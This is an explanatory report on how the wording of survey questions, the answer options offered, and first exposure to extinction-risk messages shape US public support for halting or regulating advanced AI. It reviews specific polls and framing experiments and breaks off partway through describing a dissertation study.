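# How first exposure and framing shape public judgments about halting or regulating AI

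## What do halting, regulating and framing mean here?

Researchers who study public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether people want governments to leave its developers alone, set rules for them, or make them stop. Questions about stopping became common in polls after March 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of US adults thought in September 2026 that AI was developing too quickly, and 8% too slowly. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% of respondents wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less.

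Neither figure establishes whether the public would rather halt AI development or regulate it. The same person may also answer differently depending on the options offered, the danger described, who gives the warning, and what they have already heard. Researchers call it a framing effect when stated opinion changes because a message or question stresses some considerations over others.

### From no rules to a ban

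Under the most permissive rules, a developer needs nobody's consent. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI in the United States, describes American law that year as roughly this permissive, with a firm free to train a model of any size and take any risk it chose.

Under regulation, the state lets the work go on but attaches conditions to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out increasingly strict conditions for "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Companies would first notify the government of each planned training run, the long and costly computation that produces a model. Later they might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as operators of nuclear plants already do. At the strictest level, a regulator would have to approve the run in advance, as regulators do for rocket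 launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

That top rung is a form of licensing, and a licence can apply at several points. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) separates a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop it. The case for licensing development is that thieves can steal a model before its release, and that companies use their models internally well before the public sees them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also considers a licence to release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. The scheme in *Certified Safe*, which borrows from American aircraft certification, covers the whole process from training to release. A firm that plans to use more than a set amount of computation applies for permission to train. While the model trains under supervision, the regulator lists what the firm must demonstrate, and the firm plans an experiment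 for each item. The firm may release the model only if the results satisfy the regulator.

A halt is any stop to the development of more powerful AI, temporary or permanent. A pause, or moratorium, lasts for a fixed time or until some condition holds. A ban prohibits building certain systems, temporarily or permanently. These terms overlap. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a statement calling for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. This prohibition works as a moratorium because it would last only until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely.

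"Halt until proven safe" resembles strict licensing, because under both policies nobody may build the system until somebody has shown that it is safe. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* states that a training run should not go ahead if regulators cannot satisfy themselves about the risk. *Certified Safe* counts designing reliable safety tests among the main obstacles to its own scheme. Without such tests, a regulator who applied the rule honestly would refuse every application, and the licensing law would become a halt.

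A licensing agency still differs from the Future of Life Institute's statement in that it rules on one firm's model at a time and may soon approve it, while the statement covers a whole class of systems and gives the public something like a veto. Licensing can also let existing projects continue while officials write the rules, whereas a moratorium stops them before the rules are written.

One American bill covers nearly the whole upper half of the range. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would ban superintelligence with no stated end and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. Licensing would then replace the pause. Firms would submit plans to the agency before development and obtain its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's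 *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

This overlap makes polls harder to interpret. A respondent who backs "a halt until AI is proven safe" may want the same law as one who backs "strict licensing". If a pollster counts the first answer as support for halting and the second as support for regulation, the poll will then show a disagreement that is mostly about wording.

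### Why people make up answers on the spot

About 1980 the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented. A third gave a firm opinion, according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019). Bishop called such answers pseudo-opinions. *Fictitious issues revisited*, a study of the British public, reports that people who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give opinions on policies that did not exist.

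Real issues produce a milder version of the problem. Philip Converse, whose 1964 essay started the modern debate, compared the answers that the same Americans gave in several interviews over four years. On a typical policy question, about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had answered at random. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their most recent answer should have predicted the next one better than an older answer did, but it didn't. On one question, about the roles of government and private business, the pattern was almost exactly what would be expected if some people had stable opinions and the rest answered at random. Converse concluded that many people had no real attitude on such matters, only a "non-attitude", and gave an answer out of politeness to the interviewer.

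Other scholars thought this too harsh. In *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, Pierce and Rose (1974) reanalysed the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20 to 30% of Americans held true attitudes, arguing that a person's answers can vary without being random. Christopher Achen blamed the questions for much of the variation. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1987) summarise the dispute as one over whether the vagueness lay in people's minds, as Converse thought, or in the questions, as Achen thought.

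John Zaller and Stanley Feldman found neither diagnosis satisfying. People do have views, they argued, but too many of them, and the views conflict. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, call each reason for favouring one side of an issue a "consideration", and build their account on three assumptions:

- Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, with an advantage for those a person has thought about recently.
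- People answer by averaging across whatever has come to mind.

A survey answer then reflects only a few of the mixed considerations a person holds, and a question or a news story can influence which ones. In May 1987, one respondent, a teacher, strongly favoured more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and never mentioned schools.

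Other evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it. When interviewers asked people to stop and think aloud before answering, roughly three-quarters showed some conflict on each of three issues. The thoughts people reported also correlated with their answers, at about 0.7 when they reported the thoughts just after answering. Some of that correlation may come from people justifying answers they had already given. It was nearer 0.4 when the thoughts came first, though Zaller and Feldman attribute the difference largely to errors in recording the answers. They also cite a Cold War experiment in which 37% of Americans would admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% among people who had first considered whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

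The important case for AI policy is a person who has hardly thought about the subject. That person may have only one consideration in mind, possibly one the questionnaire has just provided, and the "average" is then that single consideration. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) warned that the topic was probably new to most of their respondents and that more work was needed to tell meaningful attitudes from pseudo-opinions.

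*Public Opinion, Attitude Stability, and Education Policy* points out that opinion can be stable in the aggregate while many individuals change their minds. Switches in opposite directions cancel out, so a steady national percentage is weaker evidence of stable individual views than it seems. Some attitudes are harder to change, however. In a later reassessment of his theory, Zaller concedes that it overlooks some attitudes that political leaders find hard to shape, including those of "issue publics", groups who care a great deal about one subject. AI may well be acquiring an issue public, and a framing experiment on the general population would reveal little about that group.

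### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Druckman (2001) complained that scholars in a dozen fields used the word "framing" without a consistent definition. One distinction has proved durable.

Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of describing a policy as one that two-thirds of voters support or one that one-third oppose. An example for AI is "Companies may not train more powerful AI without a regulator's approval" and "Companies may train more powerful AI only with a regulator's approval". Both sentences allow and forbid the same things, but the first sounds like a prohibition and the second like permission. Any difference in support between them would be due to the wording alone.

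Emphasis framing stresses "qualitatively different yet potentially relevant" considerations, in the definition by Dennis Chong and James Druckman. *Framing Theory* uses this definition and notes that such framing is closer to how journalists present an issue. In the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, for example, Sanders spoke of an AI catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl. President Trump, in the same Roll Call report, described AI as a race that America was winning against China. A voter could accept both points and still lean towards a halt after hearing Sanders and away from one after hearing Trump.

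Someone whose answer changes between equivalent sentences has been inconsistent, but changing position after hearing about a new danger may just be reasoning, particularly on first exposure, when the argument raises something the person hadn't considered. Most research on AI messages concerns emphasis, so a large effect is not by itself a sign that the public is confused.

### Experiments, small samples and demand effects

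To measure a framing effect, researchers generally run a survey experiment. They split respondents at random, show each group a different text or question, and compare the answers. Because the split is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior worry about AI. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that any difference in answers therefore reflects the difference in texts, plus some random noise.

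Surveying one group before and after a message, with no comparison group, cannot support that inference, because something else may have changed people's views in between. In Navigator Research's polling, the share of people who want more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026. A researcher who had surveyed one group on those two dates and shown it a film in between could easily have credited the film with the whole rise. The first round of questions may also affect people's answers in the second, either by setting them thinking or by making them want to appear consistent.

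Asking twice does no such damage when a control group is also asked twice, because the repetition then affects both groups. Scott Clifford, Geoffrey Sheagley and Spencer Piston recommended in 2021 that experimenters ask twice whenever possible, because it makes estimates more precise. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that their reassurance about side effects comes from six experiments on fairly experienced survey-takers. That dispute is about how to improve a randomised experiment, so it doesn't support dropping the control group.

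The random error in a poll depends heavily on how many people respond. Suppose 24% of a group of 50 favour a ban. The standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's share and the true one, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For this group, it is the square root of 0.24 × 0.76 / 50, or about 6 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 36%. The shares in two groups of 50 would have to differ by about 17 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Labow's poll had 2,140 respondents and a margin of 2.9 points. These margins don't account for bias from a badly chosen sample or a loaded question.

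Another concern is the demand effect, in which participants guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. Elsey and Moss worded their 2023 question on a pause with this in mind. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, whereas another pollster had mentioned more than a thousand, and they added that other leaders disagreed.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, replicated five designs with more than 12,000 participants and argue that online experiments are largely robust to demand effects. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) credits a researcher named Sood with a less flattering explanation, that many participants don't pay enough attention to guess the purpose. If so, online experiments probably also understate how a message affects people who actually read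 it. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the newer evidence and judge the likely impact limited if the design is good. That condition matters for a workshop or focus group, where participants may know exactly what the organiser believes.

### Risk, policy, salience and action

Even a clean experiment can measure the wrong thing. Studies of AI opinion often run together four outcomes.

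Perceived risk is what people think AI might do, and how likely they think it is. Asking people how "concerned" they are is a common but unclear way to measure it. Elsey and Moss note that respondents might take the question to be about how probable a disaster is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. They therefore asked 2,444 American adults separate questions. They estimate that 9% of the public thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within ten years, and that 72% worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects.

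Policy preference is what people want done. In that same sample, 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. A person can favour either policy without expecting extinction or feeling worried. People who expected more harm were more likely to support the pause, but this correlation does not show that a message which raises alarm will raise support for a halt by a similar amount. People can also worry about AI without wanting to halt it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, yet the public preferred to slow development rather than stop it.

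Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. It matters because a candidate can safely ignore even a two-thirds majority if those people vote on other issues. Navigator Research found that people increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it behind inflation and the economy. Saad (2026) likewise reports in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war top voters' lists.

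Willingness to act means being prepared to do something about a view, such as sign a statement, donate, write to a legislator or change a vote. Agreeing with a pollster takes a few seconds and doesn't commit anyone to any of these. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the call to prohibit superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's page has shown a count of 71,390 signatures. Most people who agree have presumably never seen the page, so the gap reflects the campaign's reach as well as the public's willingness to act.

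## How much does the question's wording decide whether people want AI halted?

Soon after the open letter of March 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked Americans whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question cited the technology leaders who had signed the letter, and 69% of respondents supported the pause. YouGov also tested three wordings of a pause question, which produced 58%, 61% and 60% support. Those differences mean very little, because chance alone could easily produce a three-point gap unless more than about 2,000 people answered each version.

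Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, found less support that year with their more even-handed question, with 51% for a pause and 25% against. The wording may explain some of the 18-point gap with YouGov's highest figure, but the two organisations also sampled differently, so it is impossible to say how much.

These questions asked about a pause by itself, and pollsters have continued to ask that way. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), a survey of 1,509 adults by a commercial polling firm, 67% favoured a temporary pause, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" and described a pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". That last phrase gives someone who mainly wants regulation a good reason to say yes, because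 it presents the pause as the way to get it.

When a question names only one policy, respondents have to imagine the alternative, and many will imagine the government doing nothing. Separate questions also can't show which of two policies a person prefers when they support both. In Elsey and Moss's sample, 70% backed a federal regulator, so at least 21% must have backed both a regulator and the pause.

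### What the ban competes with

The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit that polls Americans about advanced AI, made people choose. In June 2026 it offered 1,007 likely voters three policies, two at a time. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording, which comes to this:

- **No regulation.** The makers of AI models would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
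- **Regulatory guardrails.** Companies would have to adopt safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models. These would include guardrails against extreme risks, such as people using AI to create bioweapons or AI evading human control.
- **Ban.** Building systems more powerful than today's would be "made illegal for the time being", until research had proved that such systems would be safe.

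The ban is therefore temporary, effectively a moratorium. The institute also asked respondents parallel questions about data centres in their own communities. These buildings house the computers that train and run AI.

| Choice offered | Preferred option | Other option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails 78% | No regulation 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban 63% | No regulation 17% | 19% |
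| Ban or guardrails | Guardrails 66% | Ban 21% | 13% |
| Local data centres with guardrails or without | With guardrails 73% | Without 6% | 20% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres without AI rules | No data centres 57% | Without rules 21% | 22% |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with guardrails | With guardrails 47% | No data centres 38% | 15% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was guardrails. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 − 21 = 42% of them chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. The share would be exactly 42% if everyone who chose the ban over guardrails also chose it over no regulation. Only 13% answered "not sure" when offered guardrails, so at least 42 − 13 = 29% would have switched from the ban to guardrails.

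All 1,007 people probably answered both questions, since the toplines mark two other questions as shown to only some respondents but don't mark these. However, the institute says it used split samples and doesn't identify every question involved. Even if random halves of the sample had answered one question each, the best estimate would still be that at least 42% of likely voters would pick the ban in one contest and not in the other. The sampling error of 4.2 points on each figure is far too small to explain the gap.

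The three contests also give a rough estimate of how voters rank the policies. The estimate assumes that people think of the policies as running from lax to strict, so that nobody who prefers a ban to guardrails also prefers no rules to a ban. By this estimate, about 21% of voters put the ban first, and twice as many, 42%, would take a ban over no rules but don't prefer it to guardrails. Some 17% would rather have no rules than a ban, and roughly half of these still accept guardrails. The remaining fifth did not choose between a ban and no rules.

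When the alternative to the ban was guardrails instead of no regulation, support for the ban fell from 73% to 26% among Democrats and from 56% to 18% among Republicans.

### The same pattern with data centres

A local ban on data centres would not halt AI development, since a company could build elsewhere. The questions are still useful because the ban was worded identically in both contests, yet support for it fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included guardrails. These guardrails were rules for the AI systems inside the data centres and help for workers who lose their jobs, and had almost nothing to do with the usual complaints about data centres, such as noise or electricity bills. Apparently, at least 19% of voters would stop supporting the ban because of them.

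Other polls about local data centres that summer offered different alternatives, or none. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,320 American citizens whether they supported or opposed one nearby, and 61% were opposed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that advocates AI safeguards, offered three positions in *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a Morning Consult survey of 2,202 registered voters. Of these voters, 29% thought that the costs outweighed the benefits and that communities should limit construction, 42% wanted data centres to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules protecting residents, and 14% thought communities should support construction.

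Opposition was 61% with no alternative, 57% when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, 38% when it was one with guardrails, and 29% when a middle position was available. The samples and wording differ. But "limit their construction" attracted fewer people than allowing no new data centres at all, even though it is a milder demand, most likely because respondents could choose a middle position instead.

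### Loaded options

The 66 to 21 result probably overstates support for regulation over a ban. The guardrails option named two frightening risks and described rules to deal with them, so a respondent worried about bioweapons could easily see that it addressed that worry. The ban option named no specific danger and contained the word "illegal".

The wording of the guardrails option also implied that guardrails work. Companies "would have to" prevent their models from evading human control, but the question left out the possibility that nobody yet knows how. Someone who thinks reliable safeguards do not exist might see this option as impossible to carry out, or as in effect a halt, but respondents had no way to express either view.

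These three questions included no counterargument, although *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, states that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Respondents read nothing in them about what guardrails would cost, or about what China would do while American companies obeyed a ban. Several other questions in the survey did list what supporters and critics say.

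Support for regulation seems to hold up against counterarguments. About 71% of the institute's respondents supported mandatory safety tests before release after reading that critics expected such tests to slow innovation and give the government too much control. A University of Maryland survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025) found that people were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured all five domestic regulations in the survey. The institute didn't show respondents similar counterarguments to the ban, so its 63% may also be too high.

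"No regulation" is also an unusually unpopular alternative, chosen by only 8% when the other option was guardrails. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a university survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026 that offered "minimal" regulation instead. In that survey, 25% chose minimal regulation and 59% chose strict regulation. Some of the difference between 8% and 25% comes from other wording in the two questions, but far more people seem to support a few rules than none. A ban that beats no regulation by 46 points might therefore do much worse against light rules.

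A few questions before the forced choices, 82% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents agreed that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Taken literally, they were endorsing a conditional halt. At least 48% of the sample must have agreed with that statement and then chosen guardrails over the ban.

Several differences between the questions could explain this. The statement concerned AI smarter than humans, whereas the ban would have covered anything more powerful than existing systems. People also tend to agree with statements in surveys (acquiescence). Many respondents may have heard "not until they can demonstrate control" as strict regulation that a responsible company would meet, whereas "illegal until research proves them safe" sounds like a prohibition. Before the forced choices, respondents had also answered fifteen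 questions about AI policy, many of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It is unclear from the toplines whether the question order varied between respondents.

### Stop, slow down or be careful

News organisations and universities have mostly asked about the pace of development, which is harder to translate into law. When Fox News polled registered voters in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). These were the only two options, so anyone who wanted a halt had to choose "careful" or refuse to answer, and the poll doesn't show how many voters wanted one.

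Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people more options, with four positions in its September survey on what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two positions or had no answer. The university partnered with its own schools of computing and business and had no evident stake in the result. Less than two weeks earlier, CBS News had also found that more people preferred slowing down to stopping.

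Quinnipiac's 30% is the best estimate of how many Americans choose a halt when a moderate alternative is offered, though the question was about what companies should do. A respondent might want companies to stop voluntarily and still oppose a law that forces them to. Quinnipiac's condition, "until their safety can be evaluated," is also easier to satisfy than the AI Policy Institute's proof of safety, which may partly explain why the share was higher than 21%.

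The 47% who chose "slow down" are harder to interpret because a legislature can't simply enact a slowdown. It would have to require tests that take time, limit the computing power companies use, or order a pause and then lift it. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, so many of the 47% presumably had something like regulation in mind. Others might accept a short moratorium as a way of slowing down.

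Questions about the pace of AI development are even vaguer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought the pace too fast and 27% thought it about right. About 8 in 10 also called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Supporters of a licensing agency or of a ban could cite either majority.

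### When people can support everything

For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents could rate each policy separately. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, so at least a third must have supported both.

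This need not be a contradiction, because a person could want a pause now and heavy regulation afterwards, which is roughly the order of events in the Sanders and Casar bill. But separate ratings also allow people to approve of policies that conflict. Among respondents who worked in AI or machine learning, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have endorsed both. That is probably acquiescence again, and a reason to discount the support for a pause somewhat.

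The survey also asked how companies should develop "superhuman" AI, defined as AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. Here 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop it or that development should wait until someone had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe. The organisers apparently cited this 64% in support of their call to prohibit superintelligence, but it combines the roughly 30% who wanted a permanent ban with the roughly 34%, by subtraction, who wanted development to wait for safety.

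The 64% is three times the support for the AI Policy Institute's ban when the alternative was guardrails. The institute's ban covered all systems more powerful than today's, a much broader class, which must account for some of the gap. The phrasing may also contribute. Developing a technology "only after" confirming its safety is close to the same rule as making it illegal until someone proves its safety, but the first is worded as a permission and the second as a prohibition. No one appears to have tested both phrasings for the same technology on random halves of one sample, so the size of this effect is unknown.

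### Who wrote the questions

The organisations with the most detailed questions about halting AI have a stake in the answers, and their most prominent findings suited the kind of policy that they or their allies were promoting. The Future of Life Institute published its call to prohibit superintelligence in the same month as the survey's fieldwork. The survey's headline number combined people who wanted superhuman AI banned with people who wanted it delayed. The AI Policy Institute describes its polling as independent, but in its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network, which presses for AI legislation, called the results "our polling" and concluded that "we need AI legislation now". On the cover of its June report, the institute announced that majorities in both parties prefer mandatory standards and that 86% of voters want a guaranteed off switch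 for the most powerful AI.

Both groups got their results through their choice of answer options, without falsifying anything. Combining answers can also shape a result. Americans for Responsible Innovation summarised its data-centre poll by saying that 71% wanted stronger rules or limits on construction, which is the 42% plus the 29%. One could equally add the 42% to the 14% and report that 56% of voters think data centres bring benefits and would not have communities limit their construction. A 2026 memo from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI*, similarly describes voters as supporting "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". The phrase obscures the choice between the two, on which the AI Policy Institute's respondents divided 66 to 21.

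Press releases deserve more suspicion than questionnaires. The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) claims that a local data centre attracts "majority support once safety guardrails are attached". A data centre with guardrails did win a majority against an unregulated one, but it won 47% against no data centre at all, which is the comparison that matters to a town deciding whether to allow one.

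In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and the results were close. This eases concern about the institute's online panel, whose members volunteer for surveys and so are not a random sample. But YouGov used the same wording, so the comparison can't show whether that wording slanted the answers.

Polls from groups with a stake in the result are still worth considering. The Future of Life Institute's own survey found heavy regulation more popular than the immediate pause, a result that a campaign for prohibition would not have wanted. The AI Policy Institute published its questions in full, so others can criticise them.

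### A rejection of no rules, or a second choice?

The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, and less as a demand for prohibition. If so, people choose the ban because it is the only answer that lets them object to an unregulated industry, and they don't particularly want development to stop. Alternatively, they may sincerely favour halting AI but favour good regulation more.

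The forced choices can't settle this, because both accounts predict a large vote for the ban against no regulation and a small one against guardrails. The Future of Life Institute's survey is more informative because its respondents could object to an unregulated industry by supporting heavy regulation, without also supporting a pause. Almost two-thirds supported the pause anyway. Acquiescence could explain part of this support, but probably not all of it. Elsey and Moss's respondents could likewise endorse a regulator, and half of them also endorsed a pause.

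People who choose regulation also seem comfortable with the government stopping AI systems. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% supported federal authority to block a risky one. Like strict licensing, that authority could amount to a halt if every new system looked risky. Choosing guardrails over a ban is therefore only weak evidence that people oppose a halt, since they may just want officials to judge each case.

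The evidence therefore fits somewhat better with a halt being the second choice of a larger group and the first choice of a minority, perhaps 20 to 30%. It is unclear how strongly the larger group holds that second choice, because none of these surveys tested what people would want if guardrails didn't work or if Congress failed to pass any. If Congress passed none, the choice would be between a ban and no regulation, and the 63 to 17 result would be the relevant one.

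An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking randomly assigned groups to choose between a ban and regulation, with the rules ranging from minimal to strict across groups. If people support the ban only because they reject an unregulated industry, even light rules should draw most of them away from it. If they want AI development under firm control and see a halt as one way to get it, most should still choose the ban unless the alternative is strict.

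## What happens when people first hear that AI could cause human extinction?

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of extinction risks, asked Americans to list three events that could wipe out humanity within a century. Only 12% mentioned AI, although at least 80% of every group surveyed had heard of ChatGPT. Each participant then read or watched one news item about the danger and answered the questions again. The item was probably close to a first exposure for most of them, but some may have known the argument and not thought of it when asked.

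### Seven news items and a six-month pause

The Observatory recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and assigned 50 to each of seven items. One of its two write-ups gives the total as 300, but the other gives 350, which matches seven groups of 50. Participants answered yes, no or maybe when asked whether AI labs should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and whether the US government should impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.

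After the news item, the share of participants who said "yes" to a pause by the labs rose from 24% to 39%, and the share who said "yes" to a government moratorium rose from 22% to 35%. The share who said "no" fell by 12 and 13 points respectively, so the share who said "maybe" stayed at about a third. Among people who wanted the labs to pause, the share who also wanted the government to enforce it rose from 70% to 80%. Roughly 17% of participants therefore wanted both before the news item, and 31% did afterwards.

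Changes this large among 350 people cannot be due to chance. But even after the news items, most participants did not say yes to either policy. Elsey and Moss found 51% support for a pause that same year without showing any news items, so the question and sample may affect support more than the news items do.

The items differed in what they argued for as well as in how alarming they were.

| News item | Rise in average estimate of extinction risk (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) | Rise in likelihood of voting (0–10) |
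|---|---|---|---|
| CNN: Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused | 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on why AI needs a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| *Time*: Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| *Time*: Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | about 4 | 1.3 | between 0.3 and 1.2 |
| *The Economist*: how to stop AI going rogue | about 8 | 1.5 | between 0.3 and 1.2 |
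| Fox News article: an AI "godfather" on extinction | about 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fox News video: the White House response to concerns about AI | about 8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

After the CNN and CNBC items, 54% of each group supported a pause by the labs, compared with an average of about a third in the other groups. Support for a government moratorium reached 52% in the CNBC group and 44% in the CNN group. In a Fox News group, support for a pause by the labs fell.

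Both of the most effective items featured a professor recommending a pause, the policy the Observatory then asked about. Viewers may have become more favourable because they learned of the danger, or because an expert had just recommended that policy. The extinction estimates offer some evidence that the recommendation mattered. Yudkowsky's article raised those estimates most, but it did not produce the most support for a six-month pause, perhaps because he demanded something much more drastic. The Fox video raised the average estimate nearly as much as the CNN interview but hardly affected people's likelihood of voting.

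The last column shows how likely participants said they were to vote in a referendum on a temporary halt, not how they would vote. Someone strongly opposed to a halt could also have answered ten.

The ranking of the items is also fragile, because each group had only 50 people and the Observatory ran the items as separate surveys, without describing any random assignment. In its companion write-up, the Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade better, since more than 80% of participants had some trust in CNN, CNBC, *Time* and *The Economist*, compared with 55 to 62% for Fox News. One commenter pointed out that Prolific's users lean liberal, with 74% having voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. A more conservative sample might have reversed the order.

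Alexia Georgiadis led an earlier study for the Observatory that focused on perceived risk, with 500 Dutch and American participants in ten groups of 50. After participants read or watched a news item, their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it more than articles did. On average, 40% of participants then ranked AI higher among likely causes of extinction or mentioned it for the first time.

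That 40% is hard to interpret because Georgiadis counted only increases, putting people who ranked AI lower the second time in the same category as people whose answers stayed the same. If people's lists vary a little each time they're asked, this method will record an increase in awareness even when the news item has no effect.

### Would the answers have changed anyway?

Neither of these studies had a control group, and seeing the same questions before and after a warning makes a demand effect more likely.

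In a pilot study reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people a survey that took about three minutes and included a short text on AI risk. Afterwards, 81% said the text had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson had not asked for their views beforehand, and relied on people to judge how the text had changed them. The answer options were "less supportive", "no change" and three degrees of "more supportive", and 20 of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. Wilson concluded that short explanations can readily influence the public, but this design can mislead, because people who merely wanted to be agreeable would have produced much the same result.

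Measuring beliefs before and after people read an argument shows a more modest effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls in which people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, read one argument, and estimated again. In the main poll, of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. Georgiadis's method would count the 20% as a gain in awareness and leave out the 15%.

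One of the eleven arguments was a sham. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. People's opinions of an argument are apparently poor evidence of whether it persuaded them.

In the first of the four polls, AI Impacts listed counterarguments below each argument. Twenty-one people then lowered their estimates, seven raised them and twelve did not change them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. Forty people are too few to establish the size of this reversal, but it matters for predicting the effects of publicity, because outside surveys people often hear the claim that AI could kill everyone alongside someone dismissing it.

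Larger experiments with control groups do find that extinction messages change beliefs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines and their opening lines about AI threatening humanity's existence, while a control group saw none. The headlines raised ratings of how capable AI is of causing such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point version of the scale, ratings rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

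Headlines probably have a small effect on perceived risk, and an hour-long documentary might have a larger one. These results don't show what the control group in a similar experiment would have said about a halt.

### Fear and the pause, hope and regulation

Roniger's master's dissertation at the University of Oxford addressed the choice between halting and regulating AI more directly. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks. The hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

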